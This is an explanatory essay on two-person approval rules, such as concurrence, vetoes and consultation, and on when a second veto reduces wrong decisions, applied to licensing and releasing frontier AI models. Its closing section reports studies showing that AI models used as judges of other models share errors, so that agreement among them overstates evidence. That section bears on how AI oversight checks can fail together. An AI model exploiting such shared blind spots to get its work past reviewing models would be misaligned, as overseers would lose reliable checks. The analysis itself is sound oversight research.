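# Two-person concurrence and vetoes in high-consequence decisions, and their use in AI licensing and deployment

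## What a second approval is and what it is meant to do

Some decisions take effect only if a second official or body agrees to them. Many charities and firms require two people to authorise a large payment. The US Secretary of the Interior cannot issue regulations on the disposal of coal-mining waste until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agrees. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, can pass certain laws only with the European Parliament's consent. Governments and AI companies now face the same choice about whether one person or body should approve the release of an advanced AI model alone, or whether a second should be able to stop it.

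Whether a decision improves when a second person can block it depends largely on whether wrongful approvals or wrongful refusals do more harm. If the first person works as carefully as before, requiring a second signature can turn an approval into a refusal, but not the reverse. The requirement can therefore prevent wrongful approvals, but it can also cause wrongful refusals, and it takes time in either case. This is usually a good trade for large payments, because a bank that sends £40,000 to a thief may never get it back, while a genuine payment that arrives a day late seldom hurts anyone. It would be a terrible trade for an ambulance dispatcher, because delaying or wrongly refusing an ambulance can be fatal.

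### What happens on a no, and on silence

Statutes and company policies use several words for the second party's role, but these words are a poor guide to its power. A better guide is what happens if the second party says no and what happens if it doesn't respond.

| Arrangement | If the second party says no | If it says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The decision-maker may go ahead | The decision-maker may go ahead |
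| Consultation | The decision-maker may go ahead, sometimes only after giving reasons | The decision-maker may have to wait for a time |
| Concurrence | The decision does not take effect | The decision does not take effect, unless a rule treats silence as agreement |
| Veto by objection | The decision does not take effect | The decision takes effect |
| Appeal | The earlier decision falls or changes | The earlier decision stands |

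A decision-maker may ask for advice but does not have to. Consultation is a duty to ask for another's view, but not to follow it. Under a concurrence rule, a decision takes effect only if a second, named official or body agrees. Any person or body whose refusal is enough to block a decision holds a veto. This includes everyone who must concur, though some veto holders must actively object to block a decision. An appeal comes after a decision, when someone who dislikes the result asks another body to undo it.

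Real arrangements fall between these rows. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) ranks US statutes by how heavily they burden the agency that wants to act. At the light end, the federal pesticide law provides that EPA "may consult" other agencies when it registers a product. Before EPA writes regulations under the same law, it must ask the Secretaries of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services for comments. If they reply within thirty days, EPA must publish their comments with its response, but it can proceed over their objections. The regulator that licenses hydropower dams is more constrained. It may reject another agency's recommendation only if it believes the recommendation conflicts with its legal duties, and it must publish findings to support that belief. Concurrence requirements are at the heavy end. For example, the same regulator cannot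 authorise a liquefied natural gas terminal that would affect military training unless the Secretary of Defense concurs.

A duty to consult can work as a veto. Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must consult the wildlife agencies about major actions that might jeopardise a protected species. The acting agency formally keeps its discretion, but Freeman and Rossi point out that if it disregards the recommendations, it risks civil and criminal penalties and may lose in court. In 1997 the Supreme Court wrote of the "powerful coercive effect" of the wildlife agencies' opinion. The two questions are therefore about what would follow a refusal, whatever the statute calls the procedure.

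The same categories apply to AI rules. President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI in June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the Director of the National Security Agency decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", "in consultation with" several other officials. This is consultation because none of those officials can block the decision.

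A body that must be consulted can sometimes delay a decision by withholding its opinion, even if it has no veto. The European Parliament has a right of consent over some laws and a right of consultation over others. According to the Council of the EU, it cannot overrule the Parliament when consent is required. When only consultation is required, the Council must receive the Parliament's opinion but need not follow it. A guide from the University of Portsmouth explains that the EU's Court of Justice held in 1980, in a case about the sweetener isoglucose, that the Council must wait for the opinion before it legislates. The Parliament can therefore delay a law and bargain for changes in the meantime, although it cannot withhold its opinion indefinitely.

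A US coastal regulation treats silence in the opposite way, as agreement. A company that wants a federal permit for a project on the coast certifies that the project fits the state's coastal programme, and the state must concur before the federal agency can approve the permit. Under eCFR's *State agency concurrence with a consistency certification*, the state is conclusively presumed to have agreed if its answer does not arrive within six months of the start of its review. A state that has not decided after three months must tell the applicant and the federal agency why. Even after the state has agreed or the six months have run out, the federal agency may still refuse the permit.

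The default outcome is what happens when the veto holders do not agree or do not answer, and it determines how an overworked reviewer's backlog affects everyone else. Files that the reviewer never opens are approved if silence means yes, and refused without anyone having considered them if silence means no. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that wants to test certain AI systems in real-world conditions must submit a plan to a national authority. In the text of Article 60 published by the law firm activeMind.legal, the plan counts as approved if the authority has not answered within 30 days. This does not apply in countries whose national law has no tacit approval, so an unanswered application can succeed in one member state and stall in another.

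### Other choices in the design

Besides the default outcome, anyone who sets up a second approval has to decide whether the two parties review at the same time or one after the other. EPA and the Department of Commerce jointly assess a state's coastal protection plan, and both must concur. For coal-waste rules, the Interior Department drafts them first and EPA then concurs or declines. Reviewing in sequence saves effort because the second reviewer does not have to consider what the first has refused. It also means that the second reviewer usually knows the first has already approved.

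Second approvals also differ in the evidence reviewers use and in their relative rank. Two reviewers may read the same file, or each may gather their own facts. Two trustees of equal standing can freely refuse each other, whereas a junior employee who must countersign for a director may have a formal veto but little chance of using it.

A second approval can also cover one decision or a whole class. The coastal regulation lets a state issue a general concurrence for minor activities instead of reviewing each one. Under US nuclear waste law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing decisions must be consistent with EPA standards for releases of radioactive material from a repository. Freeman and Rossi count this as a form of concurrence but note that it falls short of a roving veto, because EPA limits every licence in advance and cannot turn down a particular one. Approving a whole class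 takes little effort and works well as long as the cases in it are alike.

Some second parties can only approve or reject a proposal. When the European Parliament exercises its right of consent, for example, it cannot amend the proposal. But under the coastal regulation, the state and the applicant should try to agree on conditions that would let the state concur. A veto holder that can bargain in this way can influence decisions without blocking them.

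### Four purposes

People ask for a second approval for different reasons, and the right choice of second person depends on the reason.

A second approval is often meant to catch honest mistakes, such as a misread figure or a test result that nobody questioned. The second person then needs competence, time and a way of checking that does not repeat the first person's mistake. Personal loyalty hardly matters, and a rival who enjoys finding fault may be the best reviewer.

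A second approval can also be meant to stop a disloyal insider. Two-person control is a rule that no one may perform a sensitive act alone, and the best-known case is the military rule for handling nuclear weapons. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends the same control for computer systems. Its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* calls this dual authorization, under which a privileged command runs only after two authorised people have approved it. The Missouri Office of Administration explains in its guideline on separating duties that malicious collusion between two or more people is much less likely than misconduct by one. The second person must be able to recognise an unauthorised act, and the first must have no power over them, but they need not be able to judge whether the decision is wise. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder,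 and warns that requiring two approvals is risky when safety calls for an immediate response. If the same pair is also supposed to catch mistakes, rotation may make them worse at it, since a newcomer knows the work less well.

A second approval can also protect different interests. EPA's say over coal-waste rules makes sense because the Interior Department manages land and minerals while EPA answers for pollution. Constitutions divide powers between branches of government for a related reason. The two bodies may agree on every fact and still disagree about the decision, without either having made an error. For this purpose, the second party must want something different from the first, which creates a risk of obstruction. A power line across federal land may need approval from numerous regulators and land managers, and Freeman and Rossi observe that any one of them can effectively block it.

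Lastly, a second signature makes two people responsible for the decision, and neither can later claim that the other acted alone. Sharing responsibility can reassure an official who has to make an unpopular choice. It can also make both people careless if each relies on the other to have read the file.

### Two signatures on one payment

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, recommends a bank mandate with at least two signatories and an online system in which two people authorise each transaction (*Checklist for reviewing your charity's internal financial controls*). If a charity owes a builder £40,000 for a new roof, the treasurer enters the payment and a second trustee confirms it. This protects well against a treasurer who wants to steal, because he cannot send the money to himself without recruiting or deceiving a colleague. A related control bars people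 who claim expenses from any part in approving their own claims.

Now suppose that the treasurer is honest but the invoice is wrong, because the builder has charged twice for the scaffolding. The trustees follow the recommended practice and sign only after seeing an invoice. The second signature doesn't prevent the overpayment, because both trustees check the payment against the same incorrect invoice. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the invoice with the original order and with the work on the roof, which the Charity Commission's checklist treats as a separate control.

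The charity could choose a better-informed second signatory, such as the manager who commissioned the roof and knows the contract in detail. She would notice the scaffolding. But she may also be the person best placed to arrange a padded invoice with the builder, and if she reports to the treasurer, she may be afraid to refuse him. Choosing her would improve the charity's check on mistakes but weaken its check on insiders.

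Neither version protects the donor who gave the £40,000 for a playground. Two trustees who both want a dry building can agree in good faith to spend her gift on the roof, and only someone responsible for upholding the restriction on the money has a reason to object.

A second approval can also fail for practical reasons. Davies, of the Charity Commission's accountancy policy team, gave the example of a treasurer who signs blank cheques because the other signatories are hard to find. The bank still receives two signatures, but whoever fills in the cheque decides alone. Davies preferred to let one person sign small cheques openly and keep a real second approval for large ones, even though the charity would then have to answer no to the checklist question about whether its bank mandate requires two signatories.

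### The AI decisions at issue

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Laws define the category by computing power, cost or tests. "Approving AI" can refer to several different decisions about such a model, and a second party may have a say in only one of them.

A developer licence permits a company to develop advanced AI. Whoever grants it judges the company's staff, security and record, possibly before there is any model to test. Release approval permits the company to make one particular model available, whether to the public, to a few chosen customers or only to its own employees. The reviewer can look at that model's test results.

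Internal use, the narrowest of these, needs separate treatment because rules about release can easily miss it. A company's engineers may work with a model long before customers see it, and a model that writes code or operates computers is already acting on real systems during that time. The EU's AI Act, in the copy held by the legal database ETO AGORA, does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A veto that begins at the point of sale does not cover that earlier period.

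Access to model weights is a further decision. The weights are the numbers that constitute a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. A company may offer a model to millions of users over the internet while guarding the weights, or it may publish the weights, after which it cannot recall the copies. Deciding who inside the company may copy the weights is largely a matter of insider control, while deciding whether to publish them requires a judgement about the model's dangers. Governments can also treat weights separately. The June 2026 executive order disclaims any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing new models, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order does not address export controls. An earlier US rule, rescinded in 2025, used export controls to restrict certain model weights.

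A stop order is an instruction to suspend, restrict or shut down a model that is already in development or use. Wrongly refusing a stop order leaves a dangerous model running, and wrongly approving one shuts down a harmless model, which is the reverse of a release decision. If two officials must agree and one does not answer, the model stays on. Requiring a second approval therefore makes a dangerous model less likely to be released, but harder to stop once it is running. Under *Article 76, EU AI Act*, national authorities can suspend or terminate an AI system's testing in real-world conditions. They must give their grounds and tell the company how to challenge the decision, but the company cannot veto it.

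## How a second veto changes the number of wrong decisions

*The Architecture of Economic Systems*, by the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1985), compares how individual reviewers' mistakes combine under two approval rules. In what the paper calls a hierarchy, a proposal goes to a second reviewer only if the first approves it, and it goes ahead only if both approve. In a polyarchy, a proposal that one reviewer rejects goes to the other, so either can approve it alone. The hierarchy represents a bureaucracy, where there may be only one ministry to apply to, and the polyarchy represents a market, where an inventor turned down by one firm can try another. The hierarchy is also a concurrence rule, and simple algebra shows when the second veto is worth having.

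### The break-even point

Suppose that a share g of all proposals is good and the rest are bad. Approving a good one brings a gain B, approving a bad one brings a loss L, and refusing a proposal brings neither. Each reviewer approves a good proposal with probability p and a bad one with a smaller probability q. The two reviewers err independently, so a bad proposal that has fooled one is no likelier than any other bad proposal to fool the other. (Reviewers who share mistakes gain less from working as a pair.)

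A single reviewer produces an average value of g·B·p − (1−g)·L·q per proposal. If both must approve, good proposals get through with probability p² and bad ones with probability q², and the average value becomes g·B·p² − (1−g)·L·q². The second veto pays when this is the larger number, which happens when

(1 − g) · L · q(1 − q) > g · B · p(1 − p)

The left side is the harm avoided when the second reviewer stops bad proposals that the first approved, and the right side is the benefit lost when the second refuses good proposals that the first approved.

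In an example with invented numbers, a company considers 100 releases, of which 90 are acceptable. Each reviewer approves 95% of acceptable releases and 20% of unacceptable ones. One reviewer working alone wrongly approves 2 releases and wrongly refuses 4.5. If a second reviewer must also agree, and the two make errors independently, wrongful approvals fall to 0.4 and wrongful refusals rise to about 8.8. The second veto therefore prevents 1.6 bad releases and blocks about 4.3 good ones, which is worthwhile if a bad release does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a good release does good.

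The first reviewer approves 87.5 releases in this example, of which only 2 are bad. The second reviewer stops 1.6 of the bad releases and 4.3 of the good ones, so nearly three in four of these refusals are mistakes. A company that judged the second reviewer by this record would probably abolish the post. Yet the post would be well worth keeping if a bad release did ten times as much harm as a good release did good.

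Sah and Stiglitz suggest another way to see the result, which is to imagine that both reviewers examine every proposal. The choice of rule then matters only when they disagree. In the example, about 11.8 releases get one yes and one no, and 8.6 of them are acceptable. If such releases are worth approving on average, either reviewer should be able to approve alone; otherwise, both should have to agree. A single reviewer in effect approves half of the mixed cases at random, depending on who gets the file. Leaving aside the cost of reviewing, at least one of the two-person rules is therefore always at least as good as a single reviewer.

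The same reasoning applies to rules under which a proposal goes ahead unless reviewers object. Sah and Stiglitz point out that, if there are no coordination costs, letting a proposal go ahead unless both reviewers veto it has the same result as letting either approve it. An organisation that treats silence as consent but wants the protection of a concurrence rule must therefore let a single objection block the decision.

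The break-even point depends heavily on the quality of the proposals. If 99 of the 100 releases were acceptable, a bad release would have to do about 29 times as much harm as a good one does good before the second veto was worthwhile. If only half were acceptable, 0.3 times would be enough. The reviewers' skill matters too. Raising p, the chance that a reviewer approves a good release, from 95% to 99% lowers the break-even ratio from 2.7 to about 0.6, because a second reviewer then blocks fewer good releases. But lowering q, the chance that a reviewer approves a bad release, from 20% to 5% raises the ratio from 2.7 to 9, because the first reviewer then leaves fewer bad releases for the second to catch.

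Further vetoes soon stop being worthwhile. A third reviewer of the same quality would stop 0.3 more bad releases but refuse another 4.1 good ones, which would be justified only if L were nearly 13 times B. Each additional veto multiplies the required ratio by p/q, here 4.75, because earlier reviewers have already stopped most of the bad releases but few of the good ones.

With three reviewers, the company could also require any two to approve. In the example, that rule produces about 1 wrongful approval and 0.7 wrongful refusals, fewer of both than a single reviewer, but at least two people must examine every release. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, therefore weigh errors against the cost of evaluation when they look for the best committee size and level of consensus. Sah (1991) makes the same point about an engineering theorem that a designer can build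 a completely reliable system from unreliable parts. Such a system needs an infinite number of parts, which to an economist means an infinite cost. In the example, if L is ten times B, the second veto gains the company about 11.7 B over 100 releases. This takes 87.5 extra reviews, so the veto is worth having only if each review, including the delay, costs less than about 13% of the value of a good release.

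### A stricter reviewer instead of a second one

A company worried about wrongful approvals could tell its single reviewer to be stricter instead of paying a second one. To compare the options, suppose a reviewer gives each release a safety score and approves it if the score is above a cut-off. Scores for acceptable and unacceptable releases follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, placed so that the original reviewer again approves 95% of acceptable releases and 20% of unacceptable ones.

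| Arrangement | Wrongful approvals (of 10 bad releases) | Wrongful refusals (of 90 acceptable releases) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, original standard | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| One reviewer, stricter standard | 0.4 | 20.8 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve, original standard | 0.4 | 8.8 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve, relaxed standard | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| One reviewer who weighs two independent sets of evidence | 0.4 | 3.5 |

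A single reviewer can match the two-person rule's 0.4 wrongful approvals only by setting a cut-off so high that they also refuse nearly 21 acceptable releases. Raising the cut-off adds no information about the releases, so the reviewer just refuses more of those that look slightly worse than the rest, many of which are acceptable. A second, independent reviewer contributes evidence about each release that the first did not have.

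That advantage depends on the second reviewer being good enough. Adding a poor second reviewer is worse than having a competent first reviewer apply a stricter standard. Suppose the second reviewer approves 90% of acceptable releases and half of the bad ones. They would stop one of the two bad releases that get past the first reviewer, but would also block about 8.6 good ones. The first reviewer could have stopped one more bad release by raising their own cut-off, and would have blocked only 5.8 more good ones.

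Giving the first reviewer more time is a stronger alternative to a second veto, but only if the time is used well. Re-reading the same file changes little. If the reviewer instead runs a second, independent set of tests and weighs all the results together, the last row of the table shows fewer wrongful refusals than any other arrangement with as few wrongful approvals. Two separate vetoes, by contrast, block a release that does very well in one review and falls just short in the other, even though the combined evidence may favour it.

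Sah and Stiglitz observe that two people are not equivalent to one person who can process twice as much information as either of them, because nobody communicates perfectly what they know. By that standard, the single reviewer is better. Two reviewers can still be worth having, because one person can absorb only so much in a given time and may carry a misunderstanding from the first set of tests into the second. A company could get much of the benefit of a second reviewer by having them report their evidence in full to the first, who would then decide alone. This can lead to fewer wrong decisions than a veto, as long as the first reviewer understands the report and takes it seriously. A veto is more useful when the company can't count on that.

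### How each reviewer's standard should change

A reviewer who knows that a colleague will also check a release has good reason to set a lower cut-off than one who decides alone. In the table, both reviewers lower their cut-offs until each would approve 30% of bad releases and about 97.5% of acceptable ones. Together they wrongly refuse about as many releases as the original single reviewer, and wrongly approve fewer than half as many. A company that adds a second veto but keeps the old cut-off may refuse more releases than it wanted. If a reviewer starts approving more releases, the company also has to find out whether the reviewer deliberately lowered the cut-off or stopped reading carefully.

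In a related result, Sah and Stiglitz prove that, under the assumptions of their model, reviewers in a polyarchy should be more conservative than reviewers in a hierarchy. This is because nobody rechecks an approval in a polyarchy, and another reviewer has already rejected some of the proposals that arrive. Once reviewers adjust, a hierarchy is no longer certain to refuse more bad proposals than a polyarchy. Likewise, when a company adds a veto, a release that the first reviewer would have refused when working alone may get through.

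A larger share of bad proposals strengthens the case for a second veto when reviewers' standards are fixed, but can weaken it when reviewers adjust their standards. Sah and Stiglitz solved a version in which reviewers choose their standards, good and bad proposals have equal stakes, and errors are spread evenly over a range. In that version, the polyarchy does better when fewer than half the proposals are good. Reviewers in both organisations respond to a poor set of proposals by becoming strict, so they reject many good ones, and the polyarchy gives those another chance.

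In the 1984 version of the paper, Sah and Stiglitz judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be more plausible. That is reasonable for business ideas, most of which probably fail and few of which lose far more than a success would earn. Their judgment carries less weight for a decision whose worst possible loss is many times its best possible gain, because the result about reviewers who choose their standards assumes equal stakes.

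### Shuttle launches and AIDS drugs

The political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann applied this kind of reasoning to government agencies in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993). The space shuttle *Challenger* had broken apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Martin Landau had studied how redundancy, or the duplication of units, affects the performance of public agencies. Heimann extended Landau's theory to cover both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals.

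That extension matters because an extra office at NASA could either hold a second veto over launches or clear a launch that another office has refused, and the two have opposite effects on the numbers of wrong launches and wrong refusals. Advice to add redundancy is therefore no use until someone decides which error is worse.

Heimann's book *Acceptable Risks* compares NASA's crewed flights with the handling of new AIDS drugs by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Politicians tell such agencies not to hold up important technological advances, while the public expects protection from dangerous ones. For the FDA, the break-even point can differ from one drug to the next. Wrongly refusing another headache pill does patients little harm, because they can take an existing one, but wrongly refusing the first effective drug for a fatal disease such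 as AIDS can lead to many deaths. In the formula, B is much larger for the AIDS drug, so a second veto that makes sense for the headache pill may do harm when applied to the AIDS drug, even with the same reviewers and error rates.

Two agencies are too few to isolate the effect of the number of vetoes. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, found that NASA had not fixed the systemic causes of the *Challenger* disaster. It traced both accidents to a mixture of political and economic pressure, organisational structure and culture, only part of which would have changed if NASA had required another signature.

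### When unanimity makes wrongful approval more likely

The model assumes that each reviewer votes according to their own evidence. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that rational jurors would often not vote this way if the jury had to be unanimous. Their argument applies to any group in which every member holds a veto, with approval corresponding to conviction.

A juror who privately leans towards innocence decides the outcome only if all the others vote to convict, because otherwise the defendant goes free however she votes. She therefore considers only that case. If eleven other people have all seen signs of guilt, her own impression is probably wrong, so she votes to convict. But the others can reason in the same way, and if they do, their votes no longer show what they saw.

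Requiring unanimity can increase both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals when jurors vote strategically. Suppose that half of all defendants are guilty, that each of six jurors has a private impression that is right 70% of the time, and that the jurors vote without talking and consider convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If they all voted according to their impressions, a jury that had to be unanimous would convict fewer than one in a thousand innocent defendants. But in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's equilibrium, where no juror can do better by voting differently, a juror who leans towards innocence votes to convict 65% of the time. The jury then convicts about 19% of innocent defendants and acquits 49% of guilty ones, compared with 7% and 26% if four votes were enough to convict. As the jury grows, the share of innocent defendants it convicts under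 unanimity rises towards 23% instead of falling to zero.

*Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a later working paper, calls this lower limit on wrongful convictions the Jury Paradox. It contrasts the limit with the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Requiring more votes to convict seems like the natural way to follow that maxim.

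The paradox is weaker in small groups. Under the same assumptions, three-person juries convict 14% of innocent defendants if they must be unanimous and 22% if a two-thirds majority is enough, so unanimity still protects the innocent better. With only two reviewers, as in an ordinary concurrence rule, the problem reduces to the break-even formula. In the release example, when the second reviewer sees a warning sign and knows that the first has approved, there is a 27% chance that the release is bad. She should refuse if she thinks that a bad release does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a good one does good. Otherwise she should approve despite the warning. She therefore acts on her warning in exactly the cases where the second veto is worth having, provided that she and the company agree on how the harm compares with the benefit.

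*Committee Decisions* contains a more general version of this result. If committee members have sufficiently similar preferences and beliefs, it is an equilibrium under the best voting rule for each member to vote according to their own information. The strategic problem is therefore most serious when an organisation requires more agreement than the stakes justify, or when the members want different things.

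In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, Peter Coughlan (2000) objected that Feddersen and Pesendorfer had left out two ordinary features of a trial, mistrials and communication among jurors. In their model, a single vote against conviction acquits the defendant, but in many real criminal trials the jury must also be unanimous to acquit, and a split jury can lead to a new trial. A juror who leans towards innocence must then also consider the case in which everyone else wants to acquit and her vote to convict would prevent it. Blocking a verdict also does less damage if another jury can hear the case. If jurors can talk, they can share their impressions before they vote instead of guessing at them. In Coughlan's 1997 working paper on the same question, either change makes honest voting an equilibrium under general conditions, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other voting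 rule.

Coughlan's argument suggests that, under a concurrence rule, it matters whether a refusal is final or sends the proposal back for more tests. A reviewer who can send a release back does not have to weigh one warning sign against permanently losing a good product.

Laboratory tests partly support both sides. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave private information to people in groups of three or six, and varied whether conviction required a majority or a unanimous vote and whether the group could deliberate first. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. Yet the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, which contradicts the prediction for whole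 groups. People seem to discount their own evidence when everyone has a veto, but in these small groups they did not do so consistently enough to cancel the protection of the extra vetoes.

Discussion does not remove the problem if some members have a reason to withhold information. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen said that the unanimity rule appeared to promote discussion less well than some people had thought. For example, a reviewer who wants to approve a release may not mention a doubtful test result if it could lead a more cautious colleague to veto the release.

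## When two reviewers make the same mistake

The break-even formula assumes that the two reviewers err independently. Two people who work in the same office and read the same file seldom do. Let r be the correlation between their verdicts on bad proposals, which is 0 if the verdicts are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If each reviewer approves a bad proposal with probability q, the chance that both approve it is

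q² + r · q(1 − q)

For q = 20%, this is 4% when r is 0 and 12% when r is 0.5. When r is 1, it is 20%, so the second reviewer stops nothing that the first doesn't.

Correlation also reduces the number of good proposals lost, because reviewers who wrongly refuse the same proposals block fewer in total. The probability that the first reviewer approves a bad proposal and the second stops it is (1 − r) · q(1 − q). The probability that the first approves a good proposal and the second blocks it is (1 − r) · p(1 − p). If r is the same in both cases, it cancels out of the break-even comparison. In the release example, an r of 0.5 halves both the bad releases prevented, from 1.6 to 0.8, and the good releases blocked, from 4.3 to 2.1, so the break-even ratio stays at about 2.7.

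The benefit shrinks by the same factor, 1 − r, but the cost of reviewing stays the same. When L is ten times B, the second veto is worth 11.7 B over 100 releases if the reviewers are independent, and 5.9 B if r is 0.5. If each of the 87.5 extra reviews costs a tenth of B, the total is about 8.8 B, so the second veto is worth its cost in the first case but not in the second.

The correlation can also differ between bad releases and good ones. If r is 0.5 on bad releases and 0 on good ones, the second reviewer prevents 0.8 bad releases but still blocks 4.3 good ones, and the break-even ratio doubles to 5.3. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) extends Sah and Stiglitz's model to cover this case. Li and Hai point out that when verdicts are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be a sign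 that something has fooled all the voters.

Small correlations between reviewers' errors matter most when errors are rare. If two reviewers each approve one in 1,000 bad proposals and their errors are independent, both will approve one in a million. If their errors have a correlation (r) of 0.1, both will approve about one in 10,000.

### Programs written apart that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable systems by multiplying small error rates in this way. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and compares their answers. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a Swedish railway system that used two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. Knight and Leveson wanted to know whether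 programs written independently also fail independently.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write their own version of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and a program was accepted only after it passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a well-tested reference program.

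Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One Irvine program failed on all 323 of the cases that one Virginia program got wrong, so it could not have corrected any of that program's errors.

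Several students made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. A shared classroom did not explain the pattern either, since the common faults appeared in programs from both universities. When asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

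Reviewers can make the same mistake without influencing each other, because some cases are harder than others. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* explains joint failures this way. Suppose that half of all bad proposals never fool anyone, and the other half fool each reviewer 40% of the time. Each reviewer then approves 20% of bad proposals, but both approve 8%, twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent.

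Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and did not show that the method never works. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. Forty-eight programs passed the admission test. Two or more of them failed on the same case in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The most common mistake was again in the geometry. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

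Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that had failed more than 10,000 times. Voting could not help when two of the three programs made the same mistake, and the worst trios still failed on 419 cases.

### A payment that three people approved

In August 2020, Citibank, which handled payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It instead sent them about $894 million of its own money, according to midpage's summary of the later appeal, *In re Citibank* (2022). One person had entered the payment, another had checked it, and a third had given final approval.

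A federal district court explained in 2021 how all three people at Citibank had missed the error. Staff had to enter the transaction in Flexcube, the bank's payment software, as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it would not leave the bank. Citibank's manual required them to set three fields to the wash account, but all three people believed that setting only the one labelled "principal" was enough, so the entry looked correct to the second and third when they checked it. The software warned that money was about to leave the bank, but the warning did not give the amount, and the interest was supposed to leave anyway.

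Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and recovered about $385 million. The district court ruled that the lenders could keep the remaining $500 million or so, but Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) indicates that the decision did not stand.

The three approvals failed because the reviewers shared a wrong belief about the software and their display didn't correct it. They could have made this mistake even if they were all careful. A fourth person with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. A clerk who had never used Flexcube could have stopped it by comparing the total about to leave the bank with the intended $7.8 million.

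### A second reviewer who knows the first verdict

Reviewers can also make the same mistake because one follows the other. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this can happen even when everyone is rational. In an information cascade, people decide in turn and see the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. Eventually it makes sense for each person to ignore their own evidence and copy those decisions.

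Suppose half of all proposals are good and each reviewer has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. If the first two reviewers approve, a third whose own evidence points to refusal will still approve, because two signs are in favour and only one is against. The fourth learns nothing from the third's approval, which would have come whatever the third's evidence was, and so approves too. If reviewers follow their own evidence whenever the earlier verdicts balance out, the group settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, however many reviewers join. A majority vote among eleven reviewers who had not seen each other's verdicts would be wrong about 8% of the time.

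A weaker version of the problem can occur with only two reviewers. In the release example, a release that the first reviewer approved is probably acceptable even if the second sees a warning sign. If the second reviewer's employer judges her by how often she is right, she will approve every release the first reviewer approved. Her veto then has no effect, even if a bad release would do ten times as much harm as a good one does good.

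Reviewers can make the same mistake even when their evidence is independent. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) models voters whose private evidence is independent and whose votes become correlated only through an opinion leader. The same can happen in a committee if the director speaks first.

### AI models that review other models

Developers often use one language model to judge another's output, and may take agreement among several judges as strong evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

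More recent models also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91–93% of the pairs, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. At that correlation, when one model is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time. The second model would therefore catch only about 40% of the first one's mistakes, while an equally accurate independent judge would catch over 90%.

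Adding more models helps little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families about the relationship between two sentences, and calculated that together they carried about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. Kohli's standard of correctness was the majority view of 100 people, who themselves disagreed about many of the questions, so some of the models' errors are debatable. That objection is weaker for legal questions, on which *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

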